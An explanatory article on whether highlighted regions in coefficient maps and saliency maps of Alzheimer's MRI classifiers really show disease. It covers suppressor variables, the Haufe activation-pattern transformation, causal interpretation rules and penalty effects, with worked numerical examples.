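# Do highlighted brain regions in medical imaging models show disease? Coefficient maps, saliency maps and the hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease

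## What the maps are and what is claimed from them

Doctors often order magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the brain for people who may have Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia. Since the 2000s, researchers have trained computer models to distinguish patients' scans from those of healthy people. Along with the model's accuracy, their papers often include a brain image with coloured regions, meant to show which parts of the scan most affected the model's output. These regions frequently include the hippocampus, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe that people need to form memories and that Alzheimer's disease damages early.

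Authors tend to conclude from such a picture that the model works for the right reason and that the picture shows where the disease is. Whether either conclusion holds depends on how the picture was made.

### From a scan to a coefficient map

The usual scan for measuring brain structure is a T1-weighted MRI, in which white matter looks bright, grey matter darker and fluid nearly black. The scan is a three-dimensional grid of small boxes, called voxels, each with one brightness value. Brains differ in size and shape, so the same voxel falls on different anatomy in different people, and software has to align the scans before a model can compare them.

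*Multi-center MRI prediction models*, a study of people in a first episode of psychosis, prepares its scans in a typical way. The researchers brought each scain into a standard position, corrected uneven brightness, and used software to estimate how likely each voxel was to be grey matter. The software also warped every brain onto a common template and adjusted the values for the stretching. A person with a small hippocampus therefore gets low values there, even though the warped hippocampus has about the same outline as everyone else's. The researchers then blurred the images lightly to reduce noise. Each person's image was a grid of 91 × 109 × 91 voxels, 2 mm on a side, or about 900,000 voxels, most of which hold air, fluid or white matter. The researchers dropped every voxel with a grey-matter probability below 0.03 and kept 170,000. The model's input for each person is the list of these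 170,000 values, written x. One hippocampus (3 to 3.5 cubic centimetres) fills roughly 400 voxels.

A linear classifier multiplies each voxel value by a fixed number, its weight or coefficient, and adds up the results:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The constant b sets the threshold. A score above zero means "patient" and one below zero means "control". Suppose a toy model has three voxels, one each in the hippocampus, the temporal cortex and the visual cortex, with weights of −6, −2 and +1 and b = 3.6. A person with grey-matter values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 scores −2.4 − 1.4 + 0.8 + 3.6 = +0.6, so the model classifies them as a patient. If only the hippocampal value rose, to 0.6, the score would fall to −0.6 and the model would classify them as a control.

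Training finds w and b from scans with known labels. Many brain-imaging studies use a linear support vector machine (SVM) for this. It treats each scan as a point in a space with one dimension per voxel and fits a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, to separate the two groups by as wide a margin as possible. The weights w give the direction perpendicular to that boundary, and a scan's score depends on how far along that direction it lies. *Global gray matter changes in posterior cortical atrophy* used such a classifier on healthy people, patients with typical Alzheimer's disease, and patients with a variant syndrome that first impairs vision. The paper explains that because w has one entry for every location in the input, researchers can put each entry back at its location and draw w as an image of the brain. This image is called a coefficient map, or weight map. Each model has a single map,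 which is the same for every person the model classifies.

In the toy model, the hippocampal voxel would get the strongest colour. That colour shows only that, with the other voxels held fixed, less grey matter in this one pushes the score towards "patient". Published interpretations often go further. *Regional Grey and White Matter Changes in Heavy Male Smokers* takes a positive value on the map to mean that the patient group (here, smokers) has more tissue at that voxel than the controls, and a negative value to mean less. But w only describes how the model combines its inputs, and a voxel can have a large weight without differing between the groups at all.

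### Saliency maps

A neural network has no single list of weights that someone could draw on the brain, because it passes the scan through many layers with non-linear steps in between, and the effect of changing one voxel depends on the rest of the scan. A saliency map (also called a heatmap or relevance map) therefore explains one scan at a time: it gives each voxel a score for its influence on the network's output for that scan. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, write the simplest version as a derivative,

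S_c = ∂o_c/∂X, evaluated at X = X₀,

where X₀ is the scan and o_c is the network's output for class c, for instance "Alzheimer's". For a linear classifier this derivative is just w, whatever the scan, so the coefficient map is the special case in which everyone gets the same picture. Other methods start from the same aim and compute something different. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the output score and passes it back through the layers, dividing it up at each one until every voxel holds a share. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by how strongly the output responds to it, and enlarges their coarse sum to the size of the scan. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the scan and averages the gradients.

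Such maps are useful because they can reveal when a model relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't the feature the researchers intended. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe two examples that were discovered this way. One classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays relied on the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Alzheimer's researchers often make the reverse inference and treat a map that highlights the expected region as evidence that the model is good.

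### The hippocampus, plaques and tangles

The hippocampus is a curled ridge of grey matter, about five centimetres long, in the medial (inner) part of the temporal lobe. It lies near the amygdala and the entorhinal cortex, and most of its incoming signals arrive through the entorhinal cortex.

The disease itself is visible only under a microscope. *The neuropathological diagnosis of Alzheimer’s disease* (DeTure and Dickson, 2019) describes the two deposits that a pathologist must find to diagnose it. Amyloid plaques are clumps of a protein fragment, amyloid-beta, that build up between nerve cells. Tangles are bundles of filaments of another protein, tau, that build up inside nerve cells and push the nucleus aside. They can remain as "ghost tangles" after the cell has died. The number and location of tangles correlate with nerve cell loss and disease severity.

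Tangles usually spread through the brain in the same order. Heiko and Eva Braak divided that order into six stages in 1991, and DeTure and Dickson go through them region by region:

| Braak stages | Where the tangles are |
| --- | --- |
| I–II | Transentorhinal and entorhinal cortex, beside the hippocampus; sparse in the hippocampus itself |
| III–IV | Increasingly in the hippocampus, then also the amygdala; little in the neocortex |
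| V–VI | Most of the hippocampus and wide areas of the neocortex, with the primary sensory and motor areas affected last and least |

Pathologists assign the Braak stage from stained brain tissue after death. In *Staging of Neurofibrillary Pathology in Alzheimer's Disease*, a European exercise, 25 participants staged each case from four blocks of tissue, two of which contained the hippocampus. *Clinicopathological features of primary tauopathies* sets out the five Thal phases, the standard scheme for amyloid plaques. Plaques appear first in the neocortex, then in the hippocampus, the striatum, the brainstem and finally the cerebellum. A map that highlights the hippocampus therefore resembles the spread of tangles in the middle Braak stages much more than the spread of plaques.

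### Symptoms, atrophy and pathology

In casual use, "Alzheimer's disease" can mean the symptoms a doctor observes, the loss of brain tissue (atrophy) that MRI measures, or the plaques and tangles. The current research criteria, *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), define the disease by its plaques and tangles. By that definition, a person with these deposits has the disease even if their memory is perfect, and typical memory loss without them is not Alzheimer's disease. Amyloid scans and certain spinal fluid or blood tests can establish the diagnosis in a living patient.

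Structural MRI cannot show the plaques and tau deposits of Alzheimer's disease. It records the shrinkage of brain tissue as nerve cells and synapses disappear. Jack and colleagues list this volume loss among the markers that are not specific to Alzheimer's disease, since other brain diseases and injuries also cause it. DeTure and Dickson cite evidence that plaques and tau deposits can precede hippocampal shrinkage by decades.

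Symptoms often don't match the pathology found at autopsy. DeTure and Dickson report on 626 people in the Mayo Clinic Brain Bank whom doctors had diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. At autopsy, 74 of them did not have it and another 5 had normal brains, about one in eight in total. Only 108 had Alzheimer's pathology and nothing else. Doctors also missed cases. Of 227 people with pure Alzheimer's pathology, 83 had been given some other diagnosis, including 7 who had been considered cognitively normal. A brain bank is not a random sample of patients, so the rates may differ in an ordinary clinic.

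Researchers train many Alzheimer's models on scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American collection, usually with its clinical diagnoses as labels. A model that predicts those labels perfectly has learned to reproduce doctors' diagnoses.

### The claim in a recent paper

Bayahya, Banjar and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of multiple deep learning models with mitigation-driven approaches*, used ADNI scans of 1,346 people: 485 with dementia, 420 with mild cognitive impairment (problems with memory or thinking that fall short of dementia) and 441 healthy controls. They cut ten slices from each brain, 2 mm apart and parallel to the face, tiled them into one 512 × 512-pixel picture, and trained ten networks to sort the pictures into the three groups. The best network, ECAResNet269, reached a balanced accuracy of 74% after corrections for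 unequal group sizes, and it recognised 69% of the dementia cases.

Bayahya and colleagues then applied Grad-CAM, which gave hippocampal regions a score of 0.93 in dementia cases, 0.72 in mild cognitive impairment and 0.45 in controls. In the dementia cases, the temporal lobes scored 0.87 and the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, scored 0.82. They link the hippocampal score to where tangles first form, and conclude that the pattern "validates the model's capacity to identify the hallmark structural changes of AD". They also take the rise from controls to patients as support for the system's biological validity.

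The numbers support a weaker claim than that. The networks received MRI pictures and diagnostic labels, and the study did not compare the maps with any measurement of tau or amyloid. The anatomical match is also loose, because the first tangles form in the transentorhinal cortex, when the hippocampus has few. The team chose slices from an 18 mm slab to cover the hippocampus and its surroundings, so the maps could not have highlighted anything in most of the brain, whatever the networks had learned. The slices may even miss most of the hippocampus, because the published pseudocode places them between −8 and +10 mm on the front-to-back axis of the standard template, a stretch that contains the amygdala and, at most, the front tip of the hippocampus. If the pseudocode is accurate, it is hard to say what the 0.93 refers to.

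Resolution is also a problem. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, and by that layer networks of this family have normally reduced a 512-pixel picture to a grid of 16 × 16 cells. Each slice in the picture is 102 pixels wide, so only about three cells span the head from side to side. A patch that coarse cannot separate the hippocampus from the tissue and fluid around it.

The inference predates the use of neural networks. Hidalgo-Muñoz, Ramírez and colleagues (2014), in *Regions of interest computed by SVM wrapped method for Alzheimer’s disease examination*, used an SVM to search for the brain regions most closely linked to the disease. Their procedure repeatedly retrains the classifier, each time discarding the voxels that contribute least. The remaining voxels lay around the hippocampus, and accuracy reached 100% in some analyses. The paper presents the method partly as a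 way to understand the disease process better, which requires the remaining voxels to do much more than help classify scans.

### Three questions inside one inference

Getting from a highlighted hippocampus to "the model has found Alzheimer's disease" takes a yes to each of these:

1. Does the model use the region?
2. Does the region differ between patients and controls?
3. Did Alzheimer's pathology cause the difference?

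Each can fail while the picture stays the same, as some invented cases show.

Suppose a network classifies scans only by the width of the temporal horn, a fluid-filled cavity beside the hippocampus, and Grad-CAM highlights both the cavity and the hippocampus. Blanking out the hippocampus in every scan would not change the network's output. The map is therefore not faithful, meaning that it does not correctly show what the model used. To find this out, researchers have to alter the scans and check whether the output changes, or test the mapping method on data where they already know which regions it should highlight.

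A faithful map can also mislead. Imagine a linear model with two voxels, one in the temporal cortex and one in the hippocampus. Patients have less grey matter than controls in the cortical voxel but the same average amount in the hippocampal one. Both values drift in the same way with the scanner's calibration. The model does best by subtracting the hippocampal value from the cortical one, which cancels the drift, so the hippocampus gets a large weight. The model does use the hippocampus, even though the groups don't differ there. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Comparing patients and controls at each voxel separately, without a classifier, would show no difference in the hippocampus.

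If a region is not highlighted, that does not show it is healthy either. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that a classifier may reach its best accuracy using only a few regions, perhaps all in the medial temporal lobe. It can ignore the rest of the brain, even where the disease has damaged it.

Suppose a memory clinic contributes scans of a hundred patients in their late eighties, all with failing memory and a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Their hippocampi are a fifth smaller than those of healthy people of the same age, and the model relies on this difference. Years later, autopsies find hardly any plaques or tangles, because a different disease of old age had killed the cells. The map correctly showed what the model relied on, and the difference between the groups was real. Further work on the model could not have revealed the misdiagnosis, since the scans recorded only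 tissue volume and the labels were only the doctors' opinions. Determining which disease did the damage requires measuring amyloid and tau, in the living patient or at autopsy.

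## Why a large coefficient need not mark a diseased region

The weights of a linear classifier are hard to interpret. In the invented model with scanner drift, the hippocampus got a large weight although patients and controls did not differ there. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that well-trained models routinely produce such weights. Their paper deals mainly with recordings of brain activity, such as electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, but the algebra applies to any list of measurements. They call each measurement a channel, which in a structural scan is a voxel or the volume of a region.

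### Two channels, one of them uninformative

Suppose two groups differ in channel 1 and in nothing else. The average values are (1.5, 0) in one group and (−1.5, 0) in the other. Within each group, people scatter around the average with the covariance matrix

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Channel 1 has a variance of 1.02 and channel 2 a variance of 0.15. Their covariance is −0.30, so people with a high value in channel 2 tend to have a low one in channel 1. Channel 2 has the same distribution in both groups, and on its own it predicts no better than a coin toss.

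If the scatter is Gaussian, the best possible classifier here is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), whose weights are

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

with μ₊ and μ₋ for the two group averages. Their difference is (3, 0). The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.063) × [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02]

w ∝ (1/0.063) × (0.45, 0.90) ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

which is proportional to (1, 2). The channel without any information about the groups has twice the weight of the channel that has all of it.

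The classifier gives channel 2 a weight because channel 2 helps estimate the noise in channel 1. When channel 2 is one unit above its average, channel 1 is typically 0.30/0.15 = 2 units too low, so the classifier corrects for this by adding twice the value of channel 2. For example, a member of the first group might have values of −0.3 and 0.7. Channel 1 alone puts this person on the wrong side of zero, but the combined score of −0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = +1.1 is on the right side. Over the whole group, the noise variance falls from 1.02 to 0.42, while the gap between the groups stays at 3. With a threshold halfway between the groups, channel 1 alone would misclassify about 7% of people and the combination about 1%.

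The factor of two is partly due to the units, because channel 2 varies less. If both channels were rescaled to have the same spread within groups, the weights would be about 1 and 0.8. Rescaling can shrink the misleading weight but cannot remove it as long as the noise in the two channels is correlated.

A classifier for Alzheimer's disease can likewise put weight on head size, which the disease does not change. People with larger heads tend to have larger hippocampi, as *Automated hippocampal segmentation in patients with epilepsy* reports for healthy controls, so a volume that is normal for someone with a small head may mean considerable loss in someone with a large one. Suppose that head size is the same on average in patients and controls. Head size alone then does not help identify patients, but it helps a great deal when combined with hippocampal volume, because the model can compare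 each hippocampus with the size expected for that head. A classifier trained on both numbers will put a negative weight on hippocampal volume and a positive weight on head size. The positive weight adjusts for differences in head size and is not evidence that the disease enlarges the skull.

Researchers often make this correction themselves before training. Voevodskaya, Simmons and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of intracranial volume adjustment approaches on multiple regional MRI volumes*, call it important for estimating how much tissue the disease has destroyed, and note that there is little agreement on how to do it. Without this correction before training, a classifier can use voxels from any region that grows with head size and that the disease spares as a substitute. This could explain the weight of +1 on the visual cortex in the toy model with three voxels.

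Head size is a suppressor variable in this example. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), cites work on such variables from 1941. Its medical example is a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, so a model can diagnose better by subtracting the baseline for the patient's sex. Head movement in the scanner may also be a suppressor variable. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* gives a hypothetical example in which one measurement equals a person's test score minus their movement, and a second equals the movement alone. Adding the two predicts the score perfectly, so both get a weight of 1, although the second is unrelated to the score.

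A region that has lost tissue can also get a weight of zero. Suppose patients' hippocampi are smaller by two standard deviations and their amygdalae by one, and that the two volumes correlate at 0.5 within each group. The LDA formula then gives weights proportional to (−2, 0). The amygdala gets no weight because its volume doesn't help separate the groups once the hippocampal volume is known. If the amygdala had shrunk by only half a standard deviation, its weight would be positive, and more amygdala tissue would push the score towards "patient" even though patients have less of it. The study of heavy smokers relied on the rule that a positive weight means more tissue in the smokers, which fails in such cases.

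### Forward and backward models

Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to the direction in which a model runs. A forward model describes how the measurements come about:

x = As + ε

Here x is the list of measurements, s contains one or more hidden quantities, such as the severity of a disease, and ε is noise. Each column of A is the activation pattern of one hidden quantity, which gives the amount and direction of change in each measurement when that quantity rises by one unit. The noise includes everything the researchers are not studying, such as other brain processes and, in an Alzheimer's study, head size and scanner differences.

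A backward model starts from the measurements and estimates the hidden quantity:

ŝ = Wᵀx

The hat marks an estimate, and each column of W is a set of weights. Every classifier is a backward model. Its weights must both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and a coefficient map mixes the two effects. In the two-channel example, the weight on channel 1 amplifies the signal and the weight on channel 2 cancels the noise, but a reader can't tell which is which from the numbers 1 and 2. According to Haufe and colleagues, a pair of non-zero weights shows only that at least one of the two channels contains the signal.

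If the channels were independent, the same weights would mean something different, because each channel would contribute its own evidence about the group. One needs the covariance of the data as well as the model to know which case applies.

### From weights to an activation pattern

For linear models there is a formula that turns the weights back into an activation pattern. Subtract the averages first, so that all quantities have a mean of zero. The aim is to find a matrix A for which

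x = Aŝ + ε

holds with a noise term that is uncorrelated with the model's output ŝ. This condition puts everything that varies in step with the output into Aŝ. Multiplying both sides by ŝᵀ and averaging over all people gives

E[xŝᵀ] = A E[ŝŝᵀ] + E[εŝᵀ]

The last term is zero because of the condition, and E[ŝŝᵀ] is the covariance matrix of the outputs, Σs. On the left, ŝᵀ equals xᵀW, so the left side is E[xxᵀ]W, or ΣxW, where Σx is the covariance matrix of the data. Solving for A gives

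A = Σx W Σs⁻¹

A classifier for patients and controls has a single output, and the formula shrinks to

a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

Each entry of the activation pattern is the covariance of one voxel with the model's score, divided by the variance of the score. This is the slope of a line fitted to predict the voxel from the score. Computing the pattern only requires running the model on every scan and calculating one covariance per voxel. This avoids building the full covariance matrix, which would have 29 billion entries for a model with 170,000 voxels.

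In the two-channel example, Σx has to describe everyone together, so the variance of channel 1 includes the gap between the groups: 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27. With the weights (1, 2),

Σx w = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0)

The variance of the score is also 2.67, so the activation pattern is (1, 0). Channel 2 has dropped out, as it should.

Coefficient maps and activation patterns agree only under narrow conditions. If all channels are uncorrelated, Σx is diagonal and each entry of the pattern is the channel's weight times its variance, so the two maps have the same zeros and signs. If the channels also have equal variances, the maps have the same shape and one can read the weights directly. Haufe and colleagues note that channels in real imaging data are hardly ever uncorrelated. In structural scans they are certainly correlated, because neighbouring voxels resemble each other, the left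 and right hippocampi shrink together, and the usual blurring adds more correlation.

The method, often called the Haufe transformation, is now common in brain imaging. *Translating phenotypic prediction models from big to small anatomical MRI data* applied it to T1-weighted scans by computing the covariance between each voxel's brightness and the predicted scores on two cognitive tests. Worse predicted performance was associated with grey-matter loss and larger ventricles. The predictions came partly from a neural network, but the method could still be used because the one-output formula needs only the model's score for each person.

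### Tests on simulated and real recordings

To measure how far a classifier's weights can differ from the true signal pattern, Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. The signal that distinguished the two groups appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the groups appeared in the upper left and upper right corners. Each measurement was 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% random noise. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 measurements each, trained three versions of logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) on them, and compared the weight maps with the true signal pattern.

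| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
| --- | --- |
| Weights, no penalty on large weights | 0.44 |
| Weights, penalty that sets many to zero | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty that shrinks all of them | 0.76 |
| Activation patterns recovered from the weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the group label | in the same range as the patterns |
| Correlation of each channel with the group label | 0.87 |

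All the weight maps had large values in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These false spots recurred in nearly every repetition, and Haufe and colleagues note that they would have passed a significance test. Finding the same region in a second sample therefore does not show that it carries the signal, since a suppressor useful in one sample will usually be useful in the next.

The simulated data followed the linear forward model exactly and had about 16 measurements per channel. An Alzheimer's study may have a few hundred people and hundreds of thousands of voxels. The recovered patterns are likely to be less accurate there.

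Nobody knows the true pattern in real recordings, but EEG allows an indirect check. A small patch of active brain tissue produces a smooth distribution of voltages over the scalp, which physicists can calculate. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components of the alpha rhythm, the strong oscillation that appears at rest, from an earlier study's recording of someone sitting in a car with closed eyes. Single sources in the brain fit the activation patterns almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the best fits to the weights reached only 0.27 to 0.56. The weights were largest over the centre of the head for all five components, although three of the sources lay at the back.

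### How often it happens

The examples of Haufe and colleagues show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that these examples were special cases in which the signal was weak compared with the noise. Instead of simulating noise, they used a five-minute recording from electrodes implanted in the brain of a patient with epilepsy, who was resting with closed eyes. They cut the recording into short segments, assigned them at random to two fictitious conditions, and added an artificial signal to the segments of one condition. They varied the strength of the signal and the number of electrodes that received it, from 2 to all 38 usable ones. They then trained two linear classifiers, a support vector machine and multiple kernel learning, which first weighs the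 electrodes as groups and can leave some of them out entirely.

When the signal was weak, some electrodes that had received no signal ranked high, though they rarely made it into the top ten. These false positives disappeared when the signal was strong. Averaged over all settings, the support vector machine's weights had a cosine similarity with the true signal of 0.66 across single time points and 0.84 across whole electrodes, where 1 would mean identical shapes. An ordinary test of each electrode separately also produced false positives, but it did so when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda concluded that weights can sometimes stand in for the real difference between conditions.

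This is good evidence that coefficient maps are often roughly right, but weaker evidence that any particular map is. The noise came from one patient, so the correlations that create suppressors were always the same. The design also limited the number of false positives. When 30 of the 38 electrodes carried the signal, at most 8 could be false positives. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda say that telling which of their settings a real data set resembles is not straightforward, so someone with a single coefficient map from Alzheimer's patients cannot look up whether it falls in the range where maps are reliable.

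There is also reason to doubt that strong signals protect a map. In the two-channel example, widening the gap between the groups from 3 to 30 would leave the LDA weights at (1, 2), because they depend only on the direction of the gap and the noise covariance. By contrast, when a support vector machine strongly penalizes large weights, its weights come close to the plain difference between the group averages, which contains no suppressors. If the groups are easy to separate, such a model predicts as well as any other. This may explain part of the result, in which case the protection came from the choice of classifier and its settings and would not extend to every linear model with high accuracy.

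### Limits of the correction

The activation pattern is only as reliable as the model's output. If some noise remains in the score, every channel that shares this noise will covary with the score and appear in the pattern. Suppose a poorer model in the two-channel example ignores channel 2 and uses the weights (1, 0). Its activation pattern is (3.27, −0.30)/3.27, or about (1, −0.09). Although the second entry is small, channel 2 correlates with the score at −0.43, which would be highly statistically significant with enough people. So a channel that carries no signal, and that the model ignores, would appear on the map. Haufe and colleagues advise researchers to consider a pattern only together with the model's accuracy on new data.

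The correction also cannot separate processes that occur together. If patients are older than controls, the score will follow age as well as disease, and the activation pattern will include regions that shrink with normal ageing. This is a milder fault than a suppressor weight, because those regions do differ between the groups, but it is still serious for anyone trying to locate the disease.

For some models, the correction removes the classifier from the picture altogether. LDA weights are Σx⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), up to a constant. Multiplying them by Σx gives

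Σx Σx⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋

which is the difference between the group averages at each voxel. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses this case to show that the formula can remove suppressors completely. It also means that the result is a group-difference map, which researchers could have made without training anything. The match is no longer exact once the training includes a penalty on the weights, but the simulation suggests that it stays close, since the plain covariance with the group label did as well as the recovered patterns. An activation pattern that highlights the hippocampus mostly repeats that patients have smaller hippocampi on average.

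The activation pattern is therefore a poor guide to what the model used. Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* with models that estimate age from brain scans. They trained one model that could use only a box around the ventricles and another that could use only one hemisphere, forcing all other weights to zero. Both models' errors were at most 6% larger than those of an unrestricted model. Their activation patterns looked nearly the same and covered the whole brain, including areas the models could not use. The formula depends on the weights only through the scores, so two models with similar scores get similar patterns, even if they use different regions. Mauri and colleagues call the method highly misleading as an explanation of predictions.

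That criticism is right if the aim is to find out whether the model uses the hippocampus. The coefficient map is better for this because a voxel with zero weight cannot affect the score. The activation pattern is better for finding out whether the hippocampus differs between patients and controls. Either map alone supports at most one of these two conclusions.

It can be unclear whether a model "uses" a region. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) consider a model that includes a suppressor to remove its influence from another measurement. In the head-movement example, movement has a weight of 1, but the final score doesn't depend on it. One could say that the model uses movement or that it cancels movement's effect. They also discuss a disease linked to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model needs the patient's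 age to interpret the blood pressure, and a doctor who saw age highlighted might wrongly take it for a risk factor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard for such purposes, that a method should call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Raw weights fail this standard, and so do several popular explanation methods for neural networks, which reduce to the weights when the model is linear.

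*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) suggests another approach, which is to interpret only a model's accuracy rather than its weights. For instance, researchers can train a classifier on only the voxels of the hippocampus. If it separates patients from controls on new scans, the region contains information about the diagnosis. A related technique, the searchlight, repeats this for a small sphere around every voxel and maps the accuracies.

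### Which causal conclusions each model permits

An association between a region and a diagnosis can arise in several ways. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out how encoding (forward) and decoding (backward) models can each help tell these apart. They ask whether each brain feature varies with the experimental condition on its own, and whether it helps predict the condition when all other features are known. A group-difference map addresses the first question and a classifier the second.

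The answers mean different things depending on whether the condition comes before the brain activity, as when a person hears a sound and the brain reacts, or after it, as when brain activity precedes a movement.

| Varies with the condition on its own | Helps prediction when the rest is known | Condition came first | Brain state came first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | an effect of the condition | possibly a cause |
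| yes | no | an indirect effect | not a direct cause |
| no | yes | no effect, but gives context | no cause, but gives context |
| no | no | neither | neither |

A classifier alone cannot show whether a feature is an effect of the condition. A feature that helps prediction may be an effect or only context, the term Weichwald and colleagues use for suppressors, which they regard as informative. If a region improves the prediction without differing between conditions, it must be connected with some region that does differ. A feature that does not help may still be an effect that other features make redundant.

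They tried the rules on EEG from 17 people who were either resting or planning to reach for a target. All six brain signals they examined changed with the instruction, but only two, one from the sensorimotor cortex and one from the visual cortex, were needed to predict it. Under the rules, the other four had changed only as a result of changes elsewhere.

Alzheimer's data do not fit neatly into either column. Plaques and tangles come before the shrinkage, which suggests the first column, but the firm conclusions there require experimenters to assign the condition at random, which is impossible with Alzheimer's disease. Something else, such as age, may both raise the risk of the disease and shrink the hippocampus. The data are also usually labelled by clinical diagnosis, which rests largely on symptoms that brain damage produces. With such labels the brain state came first, so a smaller hippocampus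 can be classed as "possibly a cause" at most.

The rules also assume that researchers can detect every dependence and independence in the data, but with limited data, an effect that seems absent may just be too small to detect. The problem is worse with voxels because each one is nearly a copy of its neighbours. Almost no single voxel helps once all the others are known, so a strict test of each voxel in turn would find the whole hippocampus redundant. Combining voxels into regions first avoids this, but Weichwald and colleagues warn that it is hard to do without losing causally relevant information.

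### Models built in the forward direction

Instead of training a classifier and converting its weights afterwards, one can begin with a forward model and derive the classifier from it. Mauri and colleagues describe each scan t as

t = m + x·w_G + η

where m is the average brain at baseline, x is the quantity of interest (age, for example, or 1 for patients and 0 for controls), w_G is a map of how much each voxel changes when x rises by one, and η is noise with covariance C. Traditional group comparisons use the same equation but treat the noise in every voxel as independent, which makes them poor at predicting anything about an individual. Mauri and colleagues let the noise be correlated. Since C has far too many entries to estimate from a few thousand scans, they describe it with a limited number of shared patterns of variation, plus a separate noise level for each voxel.

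To classify a new scan, the method inverts the equation with Bayes' rule. The result is a linear classifier with the weights

w_D = C⁻¹w_G

This has the same form as the LDA formula, and w_D, like any other set of weights, contains suppressors. But here researchers get both maps from one model. They can use w_G to see what changes in the brain and w_D to see how the model makes its prediction.

In tests on age prediction with scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, the method was generally the most accurate of three when trained on up to 2,600 people. With more people, a neural network was more accurate. The w_G maps showed thinner cortex and larger ventricles at every sample size. The w_D maps changed with the sample size and bore little resemblance to known effects of ageing. Some of the noise patterns were differences in overall brightness and leftover scanner artefacts,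 which enter w_D through C⁻¹.

The team also classified 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 336 controls from a public data set called OASIS-1. The patients were 77 years old on average and the controls 44. Calling everyone healthy would have been right 77% of the time. When the model included age as a separate influence on the scan, accuracy was 88.1% and the disease map highlighted the hippocampus in particular. Without age, accuracy was 87.4%, but the disease map mostly showed the effects of ageing. The accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, so no one could have told from them that the second map was wrong.

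The researchers could correct for age because they knew everyone's age. Mauri and colleagues call this a key assumption of their method, which can account for a confounder (something that influences both the diagnosis and the scan) only if it was recorded. For the invented memory clinic, whose patients had a different disease of old age, the method would have produced a clean map of hippocampal loss, labelled as the effect of Alzheimer's disease.

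## Coefficient maps from Alzheimer's scans

The calculations so far used a known covariance matrix, so there was only one best set of weights. Real studies have far fewer people than voxels, and many different coefficient maps then fit the same scans equally well. The training procedure determines which of these maps a study produces, so any published map depends partly on that procedure.

Suppose a study has three voxels and two people, with values of (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3). The weights (−1, 0, 0) give the two people scores of −1 and −2. The weights (4, 5, −5) look completely different but give the same scores, since 4 + 10 − 15 = −1 and 8 + 5 − 15 = −2. In both scans the third voxel is the sum of the first two, so adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to the weights changes nobody's score. In general, if the matrix X holds one scan per row and v is a list of numbers with Xv = 0, then

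X(w + v) = Xw

A study of mild cognitive impairment described below had 47 people and 356,365 voxels. At least 356,318 independent directions v have this property there.

Testing on new scans can sometimes distinguish such maps. For example, a third person with the values (2, 2, 3) would score −2 with the first set of weights and +3 with the second. But in most brains, neighbouring voxels are closely correlated, as are mirror-image regions, so conflicting maps can predict almost equally well in new people too.

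### Left and right hippocampus

Most training procedures choose among the maps by adding a penalty on the weights. The two common penalties are L1, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2, proportional to the sum of their squares. An SVM uses an L2 penalty because finding the widest margin means keeping the sum of the squared weights small.

A hypothetical model predicts the diagnosis from the volumes of the left and right hippocampus. All three variables have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and higher values of the diagnosis mean "patient". The two volumes correlate at 0.98. In a first sample, the diagnosis correlates at −0.60 with the left volume and −0.58 with the right. In a second sample, these two correlations are swapped, which can easily happen by chance with a hundred people. Fitting the model minimises half the mean squared error plus a penalty of either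 0.1 × (|w_L| + |w_R|) or 0.25 × (w_L² + w_R²), where w_L and w_R are the coefficients of the left and right volumes.

| Penalty | First sample (left, right) | Second sample (left, right) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.80, +0.20 | +0.20, −0.80 |
| L1 | −0.50, 0 | 0, −0.50 |
| L2 | −0.26, −0.22 | −0.22, −0.26 |

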